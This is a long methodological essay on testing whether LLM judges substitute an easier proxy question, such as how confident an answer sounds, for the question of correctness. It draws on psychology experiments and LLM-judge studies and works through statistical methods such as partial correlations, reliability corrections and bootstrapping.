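I adapted the example from EMBER, a set of test items that *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduces.

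 The items take real answers of known correctness and word each one confidently, hesitantly or neutrally. GPT-4o, judging answers by GPT-4 with a reference answer in the prompt, gave these results:

| Wording | Accuracy on correct answers | Accuracy on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 92.7% | 82.1% |
| Hesitant | 73.7% | 88.6% |
| Confident | 91.2% | 83.3% |

Hesitant wording made GPT-4o less accurate at judging correct answers and more accurate at judging wrong ones, as we would expect from a judge that marks down hesitation. In a set with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the two changes would partly cancel, and overall accuracy would fall by only about 6 points. Confident wording had little effect and didn't lead GPT-4o to approve more wrong answers. "Does this answer admit doubt?" is therefore a better candidate for GPT-4o's proxy than "Does this answer sound confident?"

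### Filling the rare cells

Ordinary model output doesn't fill the four cells evenly. Sadi and colleagues' percentages work out at roughly these numbers of answers:

| | No hedge | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 579 | 72 |
| **Wrong** | 390 | 128 |

Hedged correct answers make up about 6% of all answers, so a tester would need some 1,600 answers to find 100 of them. Unhedged wrong answers are common, but nearly all are plain statements. Only about 11 of the wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely", and a tester would need more than 10,000 answers to find 100 like that. The tester therefore has to decide early whether a plain statement counts as confident.

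Selecting natural answers keeps the wording realistic, but the cells may differ in other ways. Sadi and colleagues asked each question both in full and with a key detail missing, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?" The incomplete questions produced about half of the hedged correct answers but only a third of all correct answers. A judge that marked down hedged answers might therefore be reacting to the vague questions rather than the hedging.

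Editing solves this problem by putting the same answer to the same question in every cell. For EMBER, GPT-4o added common expressions of certainty or doubt to existing answers, and people then checked the results for correctness and smoothed the wording. Human judges scored 87.3% on the neutral and confident versions and 87.0% on the hesitant ones, so the edits don't seem to have changed what counted as correct. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes a similar method, in which the researchers assigned the tone at random and checked that changing it hadn't changed the length. Editing can also add a misleading cue to the task itself, as Jones and Steinhardt did with function names.

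A careless edit can change the content along with the tone. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) reports that seven models scored hedged interview answers 0.41 to 1.30 points lower than confident ones. In one sample pair, the hedged answer describes Big-O notation, which programmers use to describe how an algorithm's running time grows, as "mainly" about the worst case. The confident answer drops "mainly", which makes it less accurate because the notation can also describe other cases. A judge could prefer either answer for reasons unrelated to tone.

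The text around an edit can also reveal which response is incorrect. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes correct and incorrect responses that differ only in the clause containing the answer. In one example, the incorrect response says that an action is permissible "only because of its effects" and then, in wording left over from the original, "regardless of its consequences". A judge could reject it for contradicting itself without knowing the right answer.

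Even a harmless edit may change a model's answer, so the tester needs a comparison edit that doesn't add the cue. In *Guiding LLM to Fool Itself*, Levy, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2023) had GPT-4 add misleading cues, such as a sentence that answered a slightly different question, to 600 reading passages. They discarded 110 passages because the edit had affected the right answer. On one set of passages, GPT-4's replies contained the right answer 95.9% of the time before editing and 75.7% after the cues were added. Edits without deliberate cues lowered the figure to 85.8%, a drop half as large.

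Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *First Heuristic Then Rational*. They added one irrelevant statement to each arithmetic problem. The statement either shared a name with the question, such as a fact about Judy's mother in a problem about Judy, or was a random distractor. On a set of school maths problems, GPT-4 used the statement with the shared name 35.5% of the time and the random one 21.1% of the time, so the shared name accounts for about 14 of the 35.5 percentage points.

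Li and colleagues edited existing pairs of responses only if the same model wrote both and the correct choice was objective. Responses from different models already differ in style, and when the choice is subjective, people's preferences between the originals may not carry over to the edited versions. Li and colleagues also built a set of hard items without looking at which ones their judges got wrong, because choosing items that a judge failed on would exaggerate how often it fails.

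### Matching the two prompts

Once the items are ready, the tester puts each one into two prompts that differ only in the question. The target prompt might be:

> A teacher asked for the smallest prime number greater than 50. A student wrote: "It is definitely 51." Is this answer correct? Reply with one word, yes or no.

The proxy prompt would then be:

> A teacher asked for the smallest prime number greater than 50. A student wrote: "It is definitely 51." Does this answer sound confident? Reply with one word, yes or no.

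This item is too easy for a real test, because a current model can check 51 without needing a shortcut.

The two prompts should use the same answer scale and a similar amount of instruction. If one asked for a mark out of ten and the other for yes or no, the answers could differ because of the scales, as the jurors' dollar awards did. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares a basic grading prompt with a long, detailed one. Accuracy was almost the same (96.6% and 96.0%), but the share of errors that were too lenient fell from 81% to 52%. If only the target prompt had detailed instructions, a similar shift in errors could create or hide a match with the proxy answers.

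The proxy question must also make sense whatever the answer to the target question is. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) describes a judge that checks statistical reports for wrong conclusions and slanted tone. The judge flags tone only when the conclusion is essentially right, which suits a study meant to separate the two faults. But in a two-question test, that rule would leave no way to record a wrong conclusion in a cheerful tone, which is one of the conflict cells.

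### Is the proxy easier for the model?

The simplest way to test whether a model finds the proxy easier is to compare its accuracy on tone with its accuracy on correctness. The tester can score the tone judgments because they edited the answers' tone themselves or asked people to rate it. They should measure accuracy on correctness with neutrally worded answers. On conflict items, substitution itself would lower that accuracy, so the tester would be using the suspected effect as evidence for one of its causes.

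Easier questions should also get more consistent answers. A tester can ask each question many times, or reword the prompt slightly, and count how often the verdict changes. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), five models judged every item under six conditions and replied with a single letter. The researchers also recorded the probability each model gave each letter, which can show that a verdict was close even when the letter never changes. Consistency is informative only alongside accuracy, because a judge that always says yes is perfectly consistent.

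Finally, an easier question should need less reasoning. The tester can ask each question twice, first for an immediate answer and then with time to reason, and see which question benefits more. This comparison won't always be informative, because extra reasoning sometimes makes little difference. In the study of judge design choices, accuracy was 96.5% with the default amount of reasoning and 96.4% with less.

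People don't always find tone easy to judge. Sadi and colleagues measured agreement between their raters with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was .85 for correctness, where the raters had an answer key, but only .50 for how uncertain an answer sounded. It reached 1 after the raters reread the definitions and scored the answers again. If the proxy is also no easier than the target for a model, the model's verdicts may still follow tone, but the tester can't explain this as swapping a hard question for an easy one.

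### Easy and hard versions of one question

In another kind of pair, the tester asks only the target question, once in a version where the shortcut gives the right answer and once in a version where it gives a wrong one. De Neys, Rossi and Houdé (2013), in *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity*, did this with the bat-and-ball problem. In their control problem, a magazine and a banana cost $2.90 together, the magazine costs $2, and participants had to find the price of the banana.

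In both problems, the tempting shortcut is to subtract the second number from the first. If *x* is the price of the cheaper object, the equations are:

control problem: *x* + 2.00 = 2.90, so *x* = 0.90

bat and ball: *x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10, so *x* = 0.05

Subtraction solves the control problem but gives the wrong answer, ten cents, for the ball, because the bat costs $1 *more than* the ball. All 248 students in the study answered both problems, in random order. They got the control problem right 98% of the time and the bat-and-ball problem right 21% of the time. Of those who got the bat-and-ball problem wrong, 99.5% said ten cents. The control result shows that the students could handle the arithmetic and the format. The wrong answers suggest one shortcut, since confused students would have given a variety of prices.

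The students also rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. Those who said ten cents were significantly less confident in that answer than in their answer to the control problem. De Neys and colleagues concluded that people who substitute have some sense that their answer is questionable, which challenges Kahneman's view that they don't notice. But the ratings don't show that the students knew what they had done wrong.

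*Substitution Sensitivity and the Bat-and-Ball Problem* (Machalani, Gallant and colleagues, 2020) repeated the study with 264 students and a pencil and eraser in place of the bat and ball. This time 50% answered correctly and 44% said ten cents, perhaps because more of them had seen the puzzle before. Confidence dropped again among those who said ten cents but only negligibly among those who answered correctly, so the more complicated wording alone probably doesn't explain the drop.

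RM-Bench already provides easy and hard versions for reward models. Liu and colleagues wrote each correct and each wrong response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings. In the easy pairs the correct response has the more elaborate style, and in the hard pairs the wrong one does. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) points out that a reward model that relies on length or formatting will do well on the easy pairs and badly on the hard ones. Pairs in the same style are meant to be neutral, but their lengths can still differ. Among the detailed chat responses without formatting, the wrong ones average 406 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the correct ones 351, so a preference for length would still lower a model's score somewhat.

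A tester can also remove the cue instead of making it favour the correct answer. Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr (2024), in *Meaningless is better*, used a problem similar to the Linda problem, about a woman with a colourful coat who is reading in a café. Is she more likely to be an artist, or an artist who likes to read? They replaced the descriptive words with codes such as "cdf14", which kept the logic intact but removed the stereotype. The models then made fewer conjunction errors. However, the codes may also have made the question look more like a logic exercise, and so prompted the models to apply the conjunction rule.

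Easy and hard versions are useful when nobody can put the proxy into words, as with the grammatical patterns in the MIT experiment. They show that a judge does worse when a shortcut stops working, but they can't separate shortcuts that fail together, such as length and formatting in many of RM-Bench's hard pairs. Asking the proxy questions separately can help separate them if the items include some long answers without formatting and some short ones with it.

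Separate proxy questions are particularly useful for yes-or-no grading, because a wrong verdict alone doesn't show what caused it. A grader that wrongly rejects a hesitant answer may have judged how confident the answer sounded, or it may have got the facts wrong. By contrast, a student can answer the bat-and-ball problem with any price, so the wrong answer of ten cents suggests how the student went wrong.

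## Keeping the two questions apart

If one person ranked Tom W.'s nine possible fields of study by resemblance and then by likelihood, she might notice halfway through the second ranking that she was writing the same list again. She might then wonder how the questions differ and remember that some fields have far more students than others. Her second ranking would show how she judges likelihood after a hint, but the experimenter wanted to know how she judges it without one.

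A hint like this could have hidden the result of a study by Desvousges and colleagues, which Kahneman describes in his Nobel lecture. Groups of households said how much they would pay to save migratory birds from drowning, and each group saw only one number of birds. The estimates were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People generally agree that saving more birds is worth more, so a person who saw all three numbers would almost certainly have offered more for the larger ones.

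Kahneman and Tversky (1982), in *On the Study of Statistical Intuitions*, argue that people tend to treat anything an experimenter varies systematically as relevant to the right answer. They cite an experiment in which people began to use base rates after seeing a series of problems that differed only in the base rate and the reliability of the evidence. In another experiment, people also used irrelevant base rates if nothing else distinguished the problems. They seem to have been responding to the pattern in the questions rather than reasoning better.

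The problem is worst in a factorial design, which combines every level of one factor with every level of another. The four answers about the smallest prime above 50 form a small one, since they combine correct and wrong with confident and hesitant. A judge who saw all four together could easily tell that tone was one of the factors.

The hint may also work only partly. Kahneman expects people who correct an intuitive answer to start from it and adjust too little. When researchers showed the same people several versions of problems like the one about the birds, quantity had a small but reliable effect on their answers. A tester who used this design could therefore conclude that substitution was weak when the design had weakened it.

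### When one question changes the next answer

Asking both questions can also create a match that wasn't there before. In a small demonstration, Kahneman and Tversky told people that Mr. A was 33 and weighed 190 pounds, and asked them to guess his height. People who first guessed his waist size, which gave them no new information about him, guessed that he was about an inch shorter on average than the others did, presumably because they attributed more of his weight to his girth.

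In the best-known example, from *The Context Paradox in Attitude Surveys*, Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1987) asked 180 students at the University of Illinois how happy they were with life in general and how many dates they went on each month. One group answered the happiness question first. Another answered the dating question at the bottom of one page and the happiness question at the top of the next. A third also answered the dating question first, but under a heading that introduced the questions as covering two areas of life that may matter for well-being. In a separate experiment, another 180 students rated how happy they were with their dating instead of reporting how often they dated.

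| Order of the questions | Correlation of happiness with dating frequency | Correlation of happiness with dating satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness first | −.12 | .16 |
| Dating first | .66 | .55 |
| Dating first, under a joint heading | .15 | .26 |

When students were asked about dating before happiness, their answers to the two questions had a correlation of .66. Students who hadn't just been thinking about dating showed no such link. A tester who suspected that students judge their happiness by their love lives, and asked about dating first, would therefore have found a substitution that the questionnaire had produced.

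Strack and colleagues attribute the low correlations under the joint heading to the rules of conversation. Someone who asks "How is your wife?" and then "And how is your family?" probably means the children the second time, because the other person has already covered the wife. Students who saw the two questions as a pair may likewise have taken "life in general" to mean life apart from dating. On this account, a shared context can strengthen or weaken the correlation between the answers, depending on how the respondent understands it.

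The effect of question order has not replicated well. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated a closely related study by Schwarz, Strack and Mai (1991), which asked 100 people how satisfied they were with their relationship and with their life as a whole. In the original, the answers correlated .67 when the relationship question came first and .32 when it came second. Among 7,460 people in the replication, the correlations were .38 and .44, a small difference in the opposite direction. Earlier tasks in the session might have interfered, but among the 470 people who did this task first, the correlation was .41 in both orders.

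FORRT's *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the 1991 study. The blog Replication Index cites a 2005 meta-analysis and argues that researchers outside the original team have mostly found much weaker order effects. Neither source tests the dating question directly, but a jump from −.12 to .66 in groups of 60 now looks more like a lucky result than a typical one.

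Experimenters would have reason to use separate groups even without that jump, because when the same people answer both questions, no one can know beforehand whether the first question will move the second answer closer to the first, further from it or not at all.

### A fresh context for every question

A language model's reply depends on all the text it receives with a request (its context), including its own earlier replies. Asking each question in a fresh conversation, as Li and Rui did in their experiments, is therefore the equivalent of using separate groups.

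Information can leak between the questions even when they are asked in separate conversations. If the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before each request) includes "assess answers for accuracy and tone", every target request mentions the proxy. An output form with one field for "confident" and another for "correct" has the same effect, as does a worked example that discusses both. Some chatbots also carry memories from one conversation to the next, so the tester should switch memory off or use the programming interface without memory. Each item needs its own request even when the question stays the same, because a batch containing the confident and hesitant versions of one answer recreates the factorial design.

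In the Tom W. experiment, answering one question could have influenced a person's answer to the other, so Kahneman and Tversky asked separate groups and could compare only the groups' averages. A model with no record of the first request avoids this problem. It can answer both questions about every item, so the tester can compare its answers item by item.

Asking GPT-4o the same question many times shows how much its own answers vary, not how much answers vary between models. Supporting a claim about LLM judges in general requires testing several models, and even a claim about one model has to be tested with several wordings of the prompt.

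If three models all mark down hesitant answers, that may be weaker evidence of a general tendency than three unrelated results would be, because the models may share errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared Jev, the model that returns probabilities without written reasoning, with three inexpensive LLM judges from different companies. On Jev's most confident errors, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors were independent.

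### Scoring everything in one request

Keeping questions apart costs more requests, and developers often ask a judge to score a whole rubric (a list of criteria) at once. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measures what this does to the scores. If a judge assesses each criterion on its own merits, its verdict on criterion *r* should be the same whatever other criteria are on the list:

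verdict on *r* given list *R* = verdict on *r* given list *R′*, for any two lists that contain *r*

The researchers call failures of this equality "rubric interference." They tested for it by comparing verdicts when criteria were judged separately or together, in shorter or longer lists, and in the same list in different orders. They also added criteria from unrelated conversations.

On medical conversations with yes-or-no criteria, the open model Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 88.7% of criteria whether it judged them separately or jointly. All its verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. This figure is much lower because a single changed verdict prevents a full match. If each conversation had ten criteria and verdicts changed independently, 88.7% agreement would produce a full match in about 0.887¹⁰, or 30%, of conversations. Random variation can't account for much of the change,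 since every model agreed with itself at least 98% of the time across repeated runs.

Longer lists of criteria changed the scores more. When Qwen3-32B scored answers to scientific questions from 0 to 4, the average gap between its separate and joint scores grew from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. After the researchers added irrelevant criteria from other conversations, all of this model's scores stayed the same for only 20% of answers.

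Interference can make scores more or less alike. In one example, a judge gave a response 3 out of 5 for comprehension and 3 for factuality in separate requests. When it scored both in one request, along with readability, it gave 4 for comprehension and 2 for factuality. A tester therefore can't correct a joint test by assuming that it exaggerates the match between target and proxy.

Separate verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate, either. Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1's reference verdicts on the medical conversations 72.9% of the time when it judged criteria separately and 77.3% when it judged them together. Qwen3-32B agreed more often when it judged them separately (83.0%) than together (81.5%). The researchers acknowledge that related criteria can supply useful context. Separate requests are useful in a two-question test because they show how the judge answers the target question when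 nobody has mentioned the proxy.

Rao and Callison-Burch also ran their LLM judges both on one criterion at a time and on the whole rubric at once, using 5,003 pairs of a submission and a criterion. Their main conclusions held in both setups. Jev and a similar model, Perplexity's Decider, were each significantly less accurate than the LLM judges in at most 6 of 27 comparisons in either setup.

That should reassure anyone choosing a judge by its overall accuracy, but the two-question test depends on individual verdicts. Two sets of yes-or-no verdicts can each be 80% accurate and still disagree on up to 40% of items if their errors are on different items. Rao and Callison-Burch ran a random tenth of the submissions through the whole-rubric mode a second time to measure how much verdicts vary between identical runs. A tester comparing separate and joint answers needs the same baseline.

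The most direct evidence on halo, the general impression that pulls scores on separate criteria towards one another, comes from essay grading. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had models score practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam, on five competencies. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation between a judge's scores on different competencies after allowing for essay quality, the judge's severity and each competency's difficulty.

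When six low-cost judges scored all five competencies in one call, their median halo was .31. When they scored each competency in a separate call on the same essays, the median was .16, and halo fell for five of the six judges. Sunkavalli added this comparison after registering the main study, so it is exploratory, and it covers only six judges. Part of the drop may occur because a judge that gives all five scores in one reply has its earlier scores in context when it generates the later ones.

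The remaining .16 matters to testers as much as the drop. A judge can form the same favourable impression of an essay in five separate calls and let it affect every score. Separate calls stop one question from influencing another, but they don't stop the substitution that a judge makes unprompted, which the two-question test is meant to detect.

### Choosing the settings

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At zero, the model nearly always gives its most likely answer, so a judge that leans 51% towards "yes" looks as certain as one that leans 99%. Higher temperatures reveal the difference but add noise. In Sunkavalli's audit, the choice of 0.7 accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated scores, depending on the judge. The simplest policy is to run both questions at the temperature the judge will use in practice. Some models don't let the user choose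 the temperature, and Rao and Callison-Burch had to run one of these, GPT-5.6 Luna, at 1.0.

The number of samples matters less than the number of items. If a tester asks about *m* items *k* times each, the uncertainty in the average answer is:

variance of the average = (variance between items ÷ *m*) + (variance between repeats ÷ *mk*)

With a budget of 1,000 requests, *mk* is fixed at 1,000, so increasing *m* shrinks only the first term. Suppose the variance is 0.20 between items and 0.05 between repeats. Ten items asked 100 times each give a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Five hundred items asked twice each give about 2 points, and the second answer still shows how often the judge's answers to the same item differ.

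The order of the answer options can determine the verdict, as it did for Jev in two of the conjunction scenarios. The tester should offer "yes or no" on half the items and "no or yes" on the rest, using the same order for both questions about each item. Otherwise a preference for whichever option comes first could look like a difference between the questions. Rao and Callison-Burch shuffled the options and kept each order when they switched from single criteria to whole rubrics.

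Each question also needs several wordings. A result that appears with "Is this answer correct?" but not with "Is this answer right?" is better evidence about the prompt than about the judge. The effect of rewording can also differ by language. Paraphrasing the rubric left Sunkavalli's ranking of judges from harsh to lenient largely unchanged in Portuguese but not in English.

Reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model works through before answering, should also be the same for both questions. Extra reasoning may let the judge correct a first impression, so a tester who allowed it only for the target question could miss a substitution that happens without it. Leaving the setting alone is risky because defaults differ. In Rao and Callison-Burch's main runs, the default was medium for two judges and undocumented for the third, so they repeated the runs at stated levels. The tester should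 also mix target and proxy requests throughout the run, in case the company updates the model partway through.

### Adding a joint condition on purpose

Once the separate answers are in, it is worth asking the questions together as a comparison. The judge first answers whether the response sounds confident and then, in the same conversation, whether it is correct. The tester compares these verdicts on correctness with the ones from separate requests. On conflict items, there are four possible patterns:

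| Correctness asked alone | Correctness asked after tone | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts follow tone | Verdicts follow tone | The judge may be substituting, and seeing both questions doesn't correct it |
| Verdicts follow tone | Verdicts stop following tone | The judge may be substituting, but can separate the questions when reminded |
| Verdicts don't follow tone | Verdicts follow tone | The joint format created the match |
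| Verdicts don't follow tone | Verdicts don't follow tone | No sign that tone is the proxy |

The third pattern resembles the dating result. It would be a warning to anyone whose judge rates tone and correctness on the same form, but it would not be evidence of substitution in a judge that answers only the target question.

The second pattern may also occur because the judge, like the students who saw the joint heading, treats the second question as a request for something new and avoids repeating its first answer. Items where both questions have the same correct answer can test for this. "It is definitely 53" is both confident and correct, so a judge that has learned to separate the questions should answer yes to both. If it approves the answer when asked only about correctness, but rejects it after saying that it sounds confident, the reminder has led it to vary its answers rather than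 judge correctness separately.

A further condition should ask an unrelated question, such as whether the response contains a comma, before the target question. Irrelevant criteria changed verdicts in the rubric study, so a shift after the tone question might have nothing to do with tone. Only the shift beyond what the comma question produces is evidence about the proxy.

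## Measuring substitution, with a worked example

Once the judge has answered both questions in separate requests, the tester has a table with one row per item and three scores per row. T is the judge's score on the target question, H (for "heuristic") is its score on the proxy question, and G (for "gold standard") is the reference answer. The tester wants to know whether T follows H more closely than it would if the judge were assessing only the target.

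The simplest measure is the correlation between T and H. To calculate it, convert each set of scores to a standard scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation (SD), then multiply the pairs and average the products:

r(T,H) = average of (standardised T × standardised H)

Correlation compares the order of the items, not the overall level of the scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses of LLM judges, warns against confusing order with level. A judge that gave every answer two marks too many would still correlate perfectly with the experts.

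Confident answers are often correct, so some correlation between T and H is normal even without substitution. The tester has to work out how much correlation to expect in that case.

### A benchmark for a judge that doesn't substitute

Suppose that tone and the judge's score are related only because both are related to correctness. On the standard scale:

T = a × G + e

H = b × G + f

Here e stands for everything else that affects the judge's score, and f for everything else that affects the tone. By assumption, e and f are unrelated to G and to each other. Multiplying the two lines gives:

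T × H = ab × G² + a × Gf + b × Ge + ef

Now average over all the items. The average of G² is 1 on the standard scale and the last three terms average zero, which leaves ab. Multiplying each line by G and averaging shows in the same way that a is r(T,G) and b is r(G,H). So for a judge that doesn't substitute:

r(T,H) = r(T,G) × r(G,H)

We can check the formula with a perfect judge, whose scores equal the reference answers. For this judge, r(T,G) is 1, and the correlation between its scores and tone should equal the correlation between correctness and tone.

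In *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025) derive the same product for studies of diet and health. They note that different causal relationships can produce identical correlations, so a correlation above the benchmark doesn't by itself show that tone changed the verdict. The judge might, for example, treat a confident tone as evidence when it can't check the facts.

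### An invented judge

The numbers in this example are invented. A judge scores 200 answers about drug doses for correctness and, in separate requests, for how confident they sound. Pharmacists supply the reference scores. The correlations are:

- r(T,H) = .80, between the judge's correctness scores and its confidence scores
- r(T,G) = .45, between its correctness scores and the pharmacists' scores
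- r(H,G) = .30, between its confidence scores and the pharmacists' scores

The benchmark is .45 × .30 = .135. The observed correlation of .80 exceeds it by .665, so the shared link with correctness explains very little of the match.

The partial correlation expresses this excess as a correlation of its own. It measures how closely T and H go together after the tester removes the part of each that G predicts, which is roughly like comparing answers that are equally correct:

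r(T,H given G) = [r(T,H) − r(T,G) × r(H,G)] ÷ √([1 − r(T,G)²] × [1 − r(H,G)²])

The numerator is the excess over the benchmark, so the partial correlation is zero exactly when the judge meets the benchmark. In this example, the partial correlation is .665 ÷ .852 = .78. Swapping H and G in the formula gives .37, the correlation between the judge's scores and correctness among answers that sound equally confident.

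A regression puts both influences in one equation. It finds the weights on H and G that best predict T, and on the standard scale they are:

weight on H = [r(T,H) − r(T,G) × r(H,G)] ÷ [1 − r(H,G)²] = .665 ÷ .91 = .73

weight on G = [r(T,G) − r(T,H) × r(H,G)] ÷ [1 − r(H,G)²] = .21 ÷ .91 = .23

If two answers are equally correct but one sounds one SD more confident, the judge will score it about .73 SDs higher. The weights also explain the judge's apparent accuracy, a correlation of .45 with the pharmacists. Correctness contributes .23 directly, and tone contributes .73 × .30 = .22 because confident answers in this set tend to be correct. Without that tendency, the correlation would fall by about half.

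### Correcting for noise

A judge's scores vary between runs and between wordings of the prompt, and this noise lowers every correlation. Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that isn't noise. If the correctness scores have a reliability of .90 and the confidence scores .80, the standard correction is:

corrected r(T,H) = .80 ÷ √(.90 × .80) = .94

So without the noise, the judge would rank the answers almost the same way for both questions. The benchmark needs the same correction, which raises it from .135 to .16.

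The corrected figure estimates a correlation that nobody has observed. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a paper on a system for scoring spoken English, gives a corrected correlation of .83 and cautions that it is an upper bound. A tester should report .80 as the result, with the corrected .94 beside it.

The correction also assumes that a judge's answers vary randomly around one stable answer. If the judge goes by tone in some runs and checks the facts in others, that variation is part of what the tester is looking for. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* describes a similar objection in research on intelligence tests, where critics say that correcting for measurement error takes for granted that the test measures what it is supposed to measure.

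### The same judge on conflict items

Suppose the tester writes 100 answers for each combination of correct or wrong and confident or hesitant, with each answer one SD above or below average in both correctness and confidence. The judge approves any answer it scores above average. If the variation that H and G don't predict follows a normal curve, the regression gives the approvals in the third column. The last column shows the approvals for a judge that ignores tone but had the same correlation of .45 with the pharmacists on the original answers.

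| Answers | Predicted score (in SDs) | Approved by this judge | Approved by a judge that ignores tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, confident | +0.96 | 96 | 69 |
| Correct, hesitant | −0.50 | 19 | 69 |
| Wrong, confident | +0.50 | 81 | 31 |
| Wrong, hesitant | −0.96 | 4 | 31 |

The two judges looked equally accurate on ordinary answers. Here, the judge that ignores tone is right on 276 of the 400 answers, and the other judge is right on only 230. That other judge is wrong on 162 of the 200 conflict items, which are in the middle two rows.

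The table also shows why correlations depend on the choice of items. All four groups are now the same size, so tone and correctness are unrelated and the benchmark falls to zero. This judge's correlation with the reference answers falls from .45 to .24, even though it grades exactly as before. A tester who builds a balanced set should therefore not report its correlations as if they applied to ordinary answers.

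### Why human figures look so high

The .97 for Tom W. is a correlation between two columns of group averages, one from 65 people and the other from 114. Averaging cancels most of the differences between individuals and leaves whatever they have in common, so an r(T,H) of .80 is not necessarily weak by comparison.

In the study of spoken English, one trained rater's fluency scores had a reliability of only .37, but the average of 80 raters' scores had a reliability of .98. Suppose individual rankings of Tom's nine fields were as noisy as one rater's scores, and both groups had the same underlying order in mind. Two individuals' rankings would then correlate at about .37 on average, while the average rankings of groups of 65 and 114 people would correlate at about .98.

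Averaging also raises the correlation between machine judges' ratings and people's. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had people and LLM judges rate samples of behaviour from 25 models. Their ratings of how cautious the models were correlated .60 for individual samples and .78 for each model's average. Their ratings of how deferential the models were correlated .14 and .38.

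The comparison a tester should make depends on how the scores will be used. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) calculates two ceilings for this reason. The first is how well a typical person agrees with the average of the others. The second is how well a perfect predictor could match the average, which is the square root of the average's reliability. An LLM judge usually has to judge individual answers, so the single-item correlation is the relevant one.

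The .97 is also less precise than it looks, because it rests on nine fields. The usual way to get a 95% interval for a correlation is to stretch the scale with the function artanh, which makes the error roughly normal, and then convert back:

artanh(.97) ± 1.96 ÷ √(9 − 3) = 2.09 ± 0.80

Converting back gives an interval of roughly .86 to .99. Even this interval assumes the nine fields are independent, which they aren't, since moving one field up a ranking pushes others down. Recruiting another thousand students would have made each average more precise, but there would still have been only nine fields.

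### Resampling the items

For most of the other quantities there is no such simple formula, so testers use a bootstrap, which imitates drawing a new set of items:

1. Draw 200 items at random from the 200 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep each item's T, H and G together, and recalculate all three correlations and the excess over the benchmark.
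3. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If the scores are roughly normal, the interval for the invented judge's excess of .665 would be about .58 to .75. Items that are versions of one answer are not independent evidence, so the tester should draw them together as a family instead of one at a time.

Treating repeated runs as extra items makes the interval too narrow. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. Pooling all 495 runs for a model gave intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

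Repetition reduces only the noise between runs, and Zhou and colleagues calculated the most it could achieve:

largest possible reduction in variance = 1 + (variance between runs ÷ variance between items)

The median factor across models was 1.34, which would make an interval 14% narrower. Even for the model whose answers varied most, the limit was 23%. Most problems didn't help because a model usually solved them every time or never. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* describes the same limit in human studies. As the number of participants grows, the chance of detecting an effect approaches a maximum set by the sample of stimuli, and that maximum may be low.

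Repetition is more useful for comparing two conditions on the same items, such as a judge's verdicts before and after a change to its prompt, because differences in difficulty between items largely cancel. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models were compared on the same questions, noise between runs was usually larger than noise from the choice of questions. For a single judge's correlations, a sensible plan is to run each item two or three times to estimate the noise, and to use as many items as the budget allows. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reaches a similar plan for a knowledge test on which the choice of items caused 80% of the variance. That plan adds items first, and adds extra prompt wordings only when the items run out.

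### Errors in the reference answers

The benchmark assumes that G measures correctness perfectly. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates how controlling for a noisy measure can leave some confounding in place. In its simulated data, ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths correlated .49 because both rise on hot days. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −.02. Controlling for people's rough ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of .40, reduced it only to .33, which could be mistaken for an effect of ice cream itself.

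Noisy reference answers can make a judge appear to substitute questions in the same way. Adding items makes this false positive more likely, because the leftover correlation is easier to detect in a larger sample. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's scenarios, with 3,000 cases and a reliability of .80, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% gave false positives 16% of the time. At a reliability of .40, the rate was 48%.

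Random error in G shrinks both correlations in the benchmark, so the tester can repair it by dividing by G's reliability:

corrected benchmark = r(T,G) × r(H,G) ÷ reliability of G

If the pharmacists' scores have a reliability of .70, the invented judge's benchmark rises from .135 to .19. The judge's correlation with the true answers can't exceed 1, so G's reliability must be at least .45² = .2025, and the benchmark can be at most .135 ÷ .2025 = .67. Random error in the reference answers therefore can't explain a correlation of .80.

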